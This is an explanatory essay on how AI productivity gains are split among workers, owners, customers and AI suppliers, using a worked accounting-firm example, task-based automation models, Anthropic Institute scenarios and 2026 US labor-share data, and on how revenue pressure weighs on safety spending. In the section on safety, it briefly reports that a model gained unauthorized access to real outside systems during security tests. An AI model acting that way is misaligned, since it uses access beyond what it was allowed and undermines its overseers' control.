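# Who gains from AI productivity, and how profit affects AI safety

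## The two questions and the ideas needed to follow them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sell it largely on the promise that it will help people get more done. Economists call this a productivity gain, which means more output from the same hours of work, or the same output from fewer hours. Two questions about money follow. The first is who ends up with the gain, whether workers, owners, customers or governments. The second is whether companies that make their money from AI will spend enough on making it safe, and hold a product back long enough, when both cost them money.

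Economists have argued about how income is divided between workers and owners since the early nineteenth century, and AI is a new case in that debate. The worry about safety comes from a younger field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. The two fields use different terms, and the example of a small invented firm can introduce both sets.

### A firm that halves its hours

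Suppose an accounting firm with ten staff prepares 1,000 tax returns a year and charges $1,000 for each, so it takes in $1 million. It pays each of the ten $60,000, spends $200,000 on office space, software and other expenses, and has $200,000 left for its owners. Then the staff start using an AI model that halves the time they need to prepare the 1,000 returns. This frees staff time worth $300,000 a year, and the firm pays its AI supplier, say, $100,000 a year. The remaining $200,000 could go to any of several people.

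| What happens | Who gets the $200,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Five staff leave and the other five share the money | Remaining staff, whose pay rises from $60,000 to $100,000 |
| All ten stay and work half the hours | Staff, as free time: hours fall by half, pay by only a sixth |
| Five leave; pay and prices stay put | Owners, whose profit doubles to $400,000 |
| Five leave and the firm cuts its price to $800 | Clients, who save $200 on each return |
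| Five leave and the AI supplier triples its bill | The AI supplier |
| Five leave, profit rises, and the government taxes the increase at 25% | Owners keep $150,000, the government takes $50,000 |

Real firms mix these outcomes, and some find enough new clients to keep everybody busy. The last row overstates the government's gain, because the government also loses the taxes on five salaries until those people find other work. In every row but the second, five people lose a combined $300,000 in pay. Until they find other work, the economy produces only the same 1,000 tax returns as before.

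None of these outcomes is automatic. The economist Simon Johnson uses the term "productivity bandwagon" for the common assumption that better technology brings higher wages and better lives. In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, an MIT Sloan Management Review interview about *Power and Progress*, his book with Daron Acemoglu, he argues that deliberate decisions have determined who gained and who lost. The reasoning behind the bandwagon is that a worker who gets more done is worth more, so employers bid up pay. But the accounting firm now has twice the staff it needs, and unless it can find more clients, it has no reason to bid for anyone. Lecture slides on the same argument from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, add that people also choose how to develop a technology, and that different choices produce different winners. For example, a tool could let a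 junior accountant take on a senior's cases, or it could fill in the forms without an accountant.

Economists can use a method called surplus accounting to trace where a gain went after the fact. In the 1960s and 1970s, the French research institution CERC used it to work out how large public companies' gains were divided among employees, suppliers, government, lenders, shareholders and clients (Boussemart 2014). Economists first value the change in output and inputs at the old prices. In this example, the firm saved $300,000 of labor and bought $100,000 of AI, for a gain of $200,000. Economists then check whose prices changed. If the firm cut its fee by $200 on 1,000 returns, the clients got the whole gain. *Who profits from productivity gains*, an interview by the French business school IÉSEG with two economists who use the method, presents it as a way to answer a question that ordinary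 company dashboards can hardly settle. But the method doesn't count the loss to the five people who left. They no longer sell the firm anything, so their lost pay appears only as labor saved.

### Names for the shares

For a whole economy, the usual starting point is the **labor share**, the part of income that employers pay out as wages and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* divides workers' compensation by output, where output means sales minus whatever a business buys from other businesses. Before AI, the accounting firm had $800,000 of output and paid $600,000 to staff, a labor share of 75%. If the owners keep the gain, pay falls to $300,000 and output falls to $700,000, because the firm now buys AI from another company. The labor share drops to 43%.

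Apart from taxes, the income that does not go to labor is **capital income**, which goes to the owners of companies, equipment, software, land and patents. In the same case, it rises from $200,000 to $400,000.

The level of the labor share depends on how one measures it, so figures from different sources often disagree. If $50,000 of the firm's original output merely replaced worn-out computers, subtracting that sum first would raise the share from 75% to 80%. The Bureau leaves it in, but recommends subtracting it when the question is how much workers share in what people can consume. Self-employed people's income is harder to classify, because an owner who also prepares returns earns part wage and part profit, and nobody records the split. The Bureau's quarterly measure assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, which implied that their capital had negative earnings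 for 17 quarters in the 1980s. The measure also does not show inequality among workers, because a chief executive's salary counts as labor income just as a receptionist's does.

In economics, **rent** is profit above what a supplier needs to stay in business, usually because rivals cannot match what it offers. If the original $200,000 was just enough to keep the owners in accountancy, the second $200,000 is rent, and it lasts until competitors buy the same tool and cut their fees. Rosenberg and Bertram (2024) estimate rents for New Zealand by taking the income of the market economy and subtracting employees' pay, the income of working proprietors and a reasonable return on all recorded investment. This method overstates rent when the national accounts omit investments such as a brand or a body of know-how.

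**Consumer surplus** is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. A client who would have paid $1,200 for a tax return has a surplus of $200 at the old fee of $1,000, and $400 once the fee falls to $800. Wages and profits don't include this surplus, so the labor share can fall while customers gain.

An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims bear a cost that isn't included in the system's price.

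### What a frontier developer sells

The accounting firm buys its AI, directly or through another company, from a frontier developer, which is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Some developers publish models for anyone to download, but the main business is selling access to models that stay on computers the developer owns or rents.

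InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, describes three ways of paying for Claude, the company's family of models. Businesses and programmers can connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Large customers can reserve capacity under contract. Individuals can subscribe for $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, a tool that writes software, as the biggest source of growth, and says that it and business customers together bring in more than half of revenue. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, nearly half of the company's revenue comes from customers who buy through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with Anthropic for users.

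Most of the cost comes before the first sale. In pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and say costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Once the model exists, serving another customer costs little. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists this among the features that set AI apart from ordinary machinery. Newer models cost more to serve because they work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computing. Either way, the developer has already paid for the finished model and earns nothing from it unless people use it.

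OpenAI (2024) describes how these costs led it to seek investors. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with no products, and raised $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits. It then concluded that better AI would need ever more computing power. By 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to supply that much, so it set up a for-profit arm, with a cap on what investors could earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2020, to raise more, it had to show that the technology could bring in revenue before AGI arrived, so it built its first product.

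This is a company explaining why it wanted to change its structure again, and it had reason to make each step sound unavoidable. But the scale of its need for money looks real. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, relays press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, a gap that somebody has to fund.

Anthropic is an odder case, because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 even though it seemed to have plenty of cash. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Much of the reason is probably its commitments to buy computing, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at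 the pace of the third quarter of 2026. A company can make commitments that large only if it and its financiers expect sales to keep growing very fast.

### What "safety" covers

Safety here means preventing three kinds of harm. The mildest is harm to users and the people they serve. At the accounting firm, for example, the model could invent a tax rule, an employee could fail to check it, and a client could file a false return. This kind of harm also includes bad medical advice, or a chatbot that leaves a lonely person lonelier.

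Misuse by others is a different problem, since the model does what someone asks of it. Criminals use AI to write scams and break into computers. Developers have also added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Misuse can also bring in revenue. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, though those violations may not all have been dangerous.

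Another risk is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of that time could not do this. Models have improved considerably since, and Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Those incidents fall far short of loss of control, but researchers watch for this sort of behavior. Misuse and loss of control are the main sources of what researchers call catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

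Bengio and colleagues count damage to the labor market as a risk of AI too. Here it belongs with the question of who gains.

Preventing any of this takes staff, computing power and time. Time may be the most expensive, because a rival may be selling during every week of testing before deployment (putting a model to use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it). The client with the false tax return complains, and the accounting firm may change supplier. But a stranger whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack was never the developer's customer and can't take their business elsewhere. This harm is an externality, and the developer's revenue is only a weak signal that anything went wrong.

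### Why people argue about both at once

The companies themselves discuss the two subjects together. The OpenAI Charter, an early statement of the company's principles, commits to "broadly distributed benefits" and then to "long-term safety", where it includes the concern that the last stretch of AGI development will become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says in a single sentence that the cap on investors' returns was meant both to remove the incentive to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous and to share the benefits with society. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was saying that investors providing capital on the scale it now needed wanted conventional shares. The cost of computing was therefore putting pressure on a cap meant to serve both purposes.

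In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), concedes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", but defends it as the way to share prosperity by making AI cheap enough for everyone. A reader who worries about safety will see the same purchases as a debt that only fast sales can repay, and that reading can also be right.

Competition for revenue connects the two questions most directly. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. The same competition helps set the price the accounting firm pays for AI, but what is good for the firm may be bad for safety. If five developers offer it equally good models, its AI bill falls and more of the $300,000 stays with staff, owners and clients, but each developer has less profit to spend on testing and more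 to lose from a month's delay. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, it can delay a release with less risk, but it can also charge the firm close to $300,000.

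## How automation divides income between wages and profits

At the accounting firm, AI halved the work, and people then decided who gained. Economists who study automation break each job into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one, because this largely determines whether the income goes to wages or to capital.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse who checks on patients, draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI can't bathe a patient, so that task stays the same. It can help her draft discharge instructions faster, which economists call augmentation because she still does the task. It may chart vital signs without her, which is automation. She may also take on a new task, such as checking how well an AI system ranks incoming patients by urgency.

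Suppose the hospital automates the charting. The money that paid nurses to do it now pays for software and computers, so labor income becomes capital income, which economists call the displacement effect. Care also becomes cheaper to provide, so people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Staff whose tasks were automated look for other work, sometimes in a new occupation, and some are unemployed in the meantime. If the technology creates new tasks for people, part of the income returns to labor (the reinstatement effect).

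Automation can displace many workers even when it saves a firm little money. If the accounting firm's AI cost $290,000 a year instead of $100,000, the firm would save only $10,000, but five people would still lose a combined $300,000 in pay. Economists call this "so-so" automation. This is why AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers as a whole do better if AI greatly outperforms people at the jobs it takes. A big enough saving can raise demand for the work that remains.

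### The elasticity of substitution

Economists also need a measure of how readily firms switch from workers to machines when machines get cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of capital per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of using capital:

σ = (% change in K/L) ÷ (% change in w/r)

K is the quantity of capital, L the quantity of labor, w the wage and r the price of using a unit of capital for a year. Capital income divided by labor income is rK/wL, which equals K/L divided by w/r. When capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, K/L rises by about σ%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, so the income ratio changes by about (σ − 1)%. If σ is above one, capital's income grows relative to labor's.

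Take an economy that pays 60% of its income to labor, and let the relative price of capital halve.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital per worker | New labor share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Rises 41% | 68% |
| 1 | Doubles | 60% |
| 1.5 | Rises 183% | 51% |

At 1.5, firms buy so much more capital that they spend more on it in total, even at half the price. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that AI will push the whole economy in this direction. AI agents, programs that carry out work by themselves, are quickly getting cheaper and are close to perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations. Prakken calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of the agents' adoption, though he had found no such fall in US data up to early 2026.

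For most of history, capital and labor seem to have needed each other. In Trammell's analogy from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. Accumulating capital therefore raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Trammell expects advanced AI and robotics to end this pattern because capital will no longer need labor. Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that easy substitution isn't enough to eliminate the labor share. Investors would also have to keep earning enough to go on adding capital forever, and fast progress makes that harder because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. This is a good argument against the labor share falling to zero, but it gives much less reason to rule out a labor share of 45%.

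### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the task model to calculate scenarios for the US economy up to the start of 2030. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which sells AI and filed to sell shares a month after the paper came out, so a forecast of spectacular growth would suit the company. The economists state that the views are their own, attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and report the job losses openly. Outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it.

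The model has two groups of workers. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, and AI can affect their tasks. It does not affect the tasks of the rest, such as electricians and cooks, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it saves, how much of the work it does alone, and how many new tasks appear. They also choose how hard it is to change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs.

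All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and did about a tenth of the work in those tasks. The 14% comes from records of how people used Claude in late 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The values for 2030 are assumptions, though some have a basis in history. For example, in the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, which is close to the estimated US rate for 1987 to 2017. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation.

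| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
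| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even in the middle column, the labor share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as the US share fell in the four decades after 1980. The public expects roughly this scenario. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would exceed the peak of just under 10% reached after the 2008 financial crisis.

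The labor share falls in this model because whole tasks pass from people to machines. It falls even though Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution across tasks at just 0.5. This elasticity is separate from the one for the whole economy. They treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within a single task, but substitution across tasks is hard because, for example, software that reviews contracts can't bathe patients.

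In the model's extreme scenario, AI works alone on 90% of the 30% of work it touches, so people no longer do 27% of paid work. That work had earned about 16 of labor's 60 points of national income. Each of these tasks now costs less than half as much, but customers buy only about 50% more of them, so spending on them falls to 11 points. Capital receives this on top of its original 40 points, for a total of 51. Demand for computers and other equipment also raises the return on capital, which brings capital's share to about 55%.

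Cognitive workers lose pay, jobs or both, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, their wages would end up 42% lower than without AI if wages could fall freely, with almost no extra unemployment. If wages hardly moved, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, and the rest would earn slightly more than without AI.

The model leaves out a lot, including the harm to other businesses when laid-off workers spend less. In the model, faster research adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they had underestimated the effect. Other reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

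The model's most important omission for the question of who gains is rent, the extra profit a company can earn when it faces little competition. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets, so the model has no AI supplier that can triple its prices because its customers have no alternative. It also has only one kind of capital, so data centers, office blocks and delivery vans all earn the same return. The model can estimate how much income moves from workers to owners of capital, but not how much of that income would reach AI companies.

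### The break-even calculation

Labor's share of income can fall while workers' total pay stays about the same. Suppose GDP in 2030 would be 100 without AI, with 60 going to labor and 40 to capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4. Labor gets 45.2% of that, or 59.8, almost the same as without AI. Capital gets 54.8%, or 72.6, an increase of 81%. (Korinek and colleagues add up wages directly and estimate that labor income is 0.5% above its level without AI.) Owners of capital therefore receive nearly all of the gain.

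A general rule follows. Labor income is the labor share multiplied by GDP, so it holds steady if

old share × old GDP = new share × new GDP

which means that GDP has to rise by (old share ÷ new share) − 1. For the extreme scenario this is 60 ÷ 45.2 − 1, or about 33%, and GDP rises by 32.4%. In the substantial scenario GDP needs to rise 7% and rises 8.3%. The accounting firm whose owners kept the whole gain fails the test badly. Its labor share fell from 75% to 43%, so its output would have had to grow by 75% to keep total pay the same, and instead it shrank.

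In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok applies this rule to an economy that would grow 2% a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5%, the labor share can fall from 60% to about 45% over ten years before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. At 10% growth, it can fall to 28%.

Tabarrok then compares three views of the future. In the one most optimistic about technology, growth is 10% and the labor share falls to 22.9%, but a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up labor's loss. In a moderately optimistic view, growth is 4.1%, the labor share is 51.4%, and no transfer is needed. In the pessimistic view, AI automates little and growth is just 2.1%. The labor share falls only to 56.6%, but labor still needs a transfer of 2.7% of GDP to break even, because there is almost no extra output to make up for the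 lost share. By this reckoning, the worst outcome for workers would be AI that automates a lot of work without making the economy much richer.

The arithmetic is correct, and it is a useful reminder that the labor share does not measure workers' pay. But "labor" in the formula is a total across all occupations. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, from about 37 to 26 on the scale where GDP without AI is 100, and pay in all other occupations rises by nearly the same amount. The total therefore barely changes, even though some accountants lose their jobs and electricians get large raises.

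According to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), nearly 14% of workers in this scenario lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. The model probably overstates how well those who do find work would fare. In it, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which by then is a third higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues themselves cite research in which laid-off workers took pay cuts of 10% to 20% in their next jobs, and the losses were concentrated among people who changed occupation.

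They calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's gain would be almost three times these workers' loss, enough to fund the transfers. But they point out that new technology has never prompted transfers this large, and that workers hurt by earlier shocks, such as competition from Chinese imports, mostly weren't compensated.

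Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, accepts that a stable total does not protect every worker, but considers this concern too gloomy. A retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting, and changing what governments tax could provide part of the compensation. As precedents, he cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's payment of roughly 5% of GDP to compensate slaveowners for abolition.

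The point about retirement is sound over ten years, though Tabarrok concedes that retirement does little by 2030, when nearly one in five cognitive workers are already out of a job in the extreme scenario. The precedents are weaker. One was an emergency measure and the other a single settlement, whereas cognitive workers would need support every year that the gap lasted. The British payment also went to the owners, and the people whose labor they had taken got nothing. That payment shows that a government can find the money, which few people doubt, but is weak evidence that the money would go to those who had lost their work.

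### When machines lower wages

The near-perfect balance in the extreme scenario also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why with a very simple model. Suppose machines can do everything that people do. Output is then

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. People and machines are perfect substitutes, so only their sum matters. Doubling both K and H + M doubles output.

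In the short run, the stock of ordinary capital (K), such as buildings and equipment, is fixed. The owner of each added unit of machine labor earns the going wage for its work. But more labor now shares the same capital, so the next hour of work adds less output and the wage falls. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that the owners of ordinary capital gain exactly what the existing labor loses. For example, if machines double the supply of labor, labor as a whole (people plus machines) always earns 60% of output, and σ is one, then output and the income of ordinary capital both rise 52%, while human wages fall 24%.

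If ordinary capital then doubles too, output reaches twice its original level and the wage returns to where it began, while people's share of income has halved to 30%. The labor share can fall this way without lowering wages only if people can build more of whatever works alongside labor.

If production needs land or some other resource in fixed supply, the owners of that resource eventually collect the gains from automation, and real wages fall permanently. Even if production needs no land, workers can still lose because richer people will outbid them for housing. Korinek and Stiglitz add that taxing such fixed resources would not discourage production, so in principle a government could use the tax to compensate workers at little cost.

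The Anthropic Institute scenarios fall between the short-run and long-run cases. Korinek and colleagues assume the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of using it, and also test other values.

| Extreme scenario: growth in capital per 1% rise in its price | GDP | Average wage | Labor share | Total labor income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% | −17% |
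| 3% (main case) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% | about 0 |
| Unlimited, at an unchanged price | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% | +17% |

The last column multiplies the labor share by GDP and compares the result with the case without AI. Total labor income can be a sixth lower or a sixth higher with the same AI, so the "almost unchanged" result depends partly on the choice of 3%. Korinek and colleagues say that nobody has measured this number. They acknowledge that their choice is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but defend it by arguing that investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it in a year or two. That may be right for data centers, but it is harder to believe if power plants and transmission lines take longer.

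So-so automation hurts workers even more. In one test, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. GDP rises 7.2%, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain, so Tabarrok's argument that growth makes compensation affordable would barely apply.

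### Whether companies automate too much

Korinek and colleagues assume that technology determines the split between automation and augmentation, and that firms take it as given. Daron Acemoglu, who wrote *Power and Progress* with Simon Johnson, thinks people choose the split, and choose badly. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that recent technology has automated too much and created too few new tasks. They blame this for stagnant demand for labor, a lower labor share, more inequality and slower productivity growth. Other work of theirs, summarized by the labor economics institute IZA, attributes slower US employment growth over three decades to faster displacement of workers by automation, slower creation of new tasks for them, and slower productivity growth.

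A firm can profit from automating a task even when this makes the economy poorer. Suppose an accountant earns $60,000, an AI system that does the same work costs $50,000 to run, and the accountant's best alternative job would produce $40,000 of value. The firm saves $10,000 by switching. The economy uses $50,000 of resources to free a person who then produces $40,000 elsewhere, so it loses $10,000. A tax on wages but not on software creates a similar gap between the firm's gain and the economy's. Korinek and Stiglitz reach a related result for inventors, whose most profitable invention can leave society with worse options even if redistribution costs nothing.

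In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) put more of the blame on the companies that develop AI. They say that these companies and their customers have the wrong incentives, that earlier choices lock in later ones, and that the industry holds a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". They propose AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by helping people do their present tasks better, take on new ones and learn faster.

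If the split between automation and augmentation is a choice, that choice greatly affects how much income goes to workers. In the Anthropic Institute model, a task that AI makes 50% cheaper adds about the same amount to productivity whether AI does it alone or helps a worker do it. But automation shifts the task's entire wage bill to capital, while augmentation leaves the task with the worker. Choosing augmentation would sacrifice some growth, because automation also attracts more investment, but workers would keep a larger share of the resulting income.

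The evidence that companies automate too much is weaker than the argument that they could. In a passage quoted by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that they "lack definitive evidence" that research money is going to the wrong kind of AI, and argue only that there is no reason to expect the market to strike a good balance. Automation may also slow on its own. Korinek and Stiglitz describe older theories in which inventors shift from saving labor to saving capital as labor's share of costs shrinks, though they doubt that this would necessarily stop the development of machines that replace workers entirely.

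The economist Joshua Gans raises a more basic objection in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. He shares the wish for more equal outcomes but doubts that anyone could tell from the 2026 paper which technologies count as pro-worker. For example, the tool that lets a junior accountant take on a senior's cases makes the junior's skills more valuable and the senior's experience less valuable, and the firm may then decide it needs fewer accountants at both levels.

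## Who has received the gains so far

Gans argues that it may be hard to tell in advance which technologies will favor workers. By late 2026, however, economists had several years of data on who had gained from AI. In the United States, workers' share of income was at a record low, but AI probably explains only part of the decline, because most of it came before chatbots went on sale. Studies that try to isolate AI's effect mostly find small changes in pay and a clearer drop in the hiring of young people. The largest profits have gone to a company that designs chips.

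### The labor share in 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US businesses outside farming paid 52.7% of their output to workers in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. By a second measure, employees' wages and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is less than half.

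| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' pay as a share of nonfarm business output | 66.2% in late 1960; mostly 54–57% since 2010 | 53.7% in the first quarter, 52.8% in the second, 52.7% in the third |
| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 58% in 1980; 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 | 49.6% in the third quarter |

The history in the first row comes from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and the history in the second row comes from *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios).

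The labor share fell on both measures. The figures of 51.4% for the third quarter of 2025 and 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 don't show a rise, because they come from different measures. The Bureau's measure covers only businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their own work. The other measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay as labor income. It divides that pay by a total that includes all the income of the self-employed and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which lowers the share. Including government raises the share, because most government output consists of pay, but not by enough to close the gap.

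The second measure fell 1.8 points in a year, after falling 6.6 points in the previous 45 years. Statisticians revise these figures for years, and the revisions may remove some of the latest drop or move it to an earlier period.

Workers' hourly pay, after inflation, still rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Over the same year, nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows total corporate profits rising by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. Together, these increases equal nearly 2% of GDP.

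Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI caused the split. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Daco thinks the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and slower hiring by companies that had overhired after the pandemic. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies, and he sees nothing to stop the labor share from falling below 50%. Axios names other long-standing causes, including weaker private-sector unions and the movement of work abroad.

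The Bureau's measure had lost about ten points by 2010, which supports Daco on the long decline. The dates are less helpful for 2026, because AI can raise the profit share without replacing any workers when the companies that sell AI equipment earn so much. Nvidia, which designs most of the specialized chips that run AI, made $65.3 billion of net income in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, its yearly profit would equal about 0.8% of US GDP, although the national accounts would not count all of it as US income. The labor share has fallen, which Prakken calls a "surefire marker" of AI agents replacing workers, but a boom in chip sales could also cause that.

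### Pay and hiring in jobs exposed to AI

Researchers isolate AI's effect by comparing people or industries that are more exposed to it with those that are less exposed. They have good evidence that AI helps people do more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews two of the best-known studies. Among 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, AI assistance raised problems solved per hour by 15%, and newer agents improved most. In an experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time for a writing task by 40% and improved quality by 18%. Neither study shows who gained financially from these improvements.

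In 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Their earnings and hours hardly changed, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay.

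The Danish study is careful, but it covers the chatbots of two or three years ago in a country where pay responds slowly. Makridis and Johnston point out that collective agreements cover roughly 82% of Danish workers, compared with about 12% of American workers. They add that comparing users with non-users in the same occupation misses any effect on a whole industry or region, such as new firms moving in.

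Their own study uses records covering more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. It compares industries within a state by how many of their pre-pandemic jobs involved tasks that AI can do. By 2024, industries with exposure one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between industries) had about 10% higher output, 3.9% higher employment and a 4.8% higher total wage bill.

Take an industry with output of 100 that pays 60 to its workers. After the change its output is 110 and its wage bill is 62.9, so workers receive 2.9 of the extra 10, or 29 cents of each added dollar. The labor share falls from 60% to about 57%. (Makridis and Johnston describe this as a fall of five percentage points, but their own figures give about three.)

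The type of exposure also mattered. Employment rose about 4% where AI needed a person to work with it. Where AI could do tasks alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. Both results fit the task model.

The timing casts doubt on whether AI caused these effects. They start in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that only a limited group could try that year. Those tools seem too small to explain a 10% rise in output. The method controls for anything that affected an entire industry or an entire state, but the more computer-heavy parts of an industry may have been growing faster for other reasons. The 29-cent figure is better read as describing how growth in these industries was shared than as measuring AI's effect.

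Young workers show the clearest sign of harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after controlling for changes at each employer. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and salaries barely changed.

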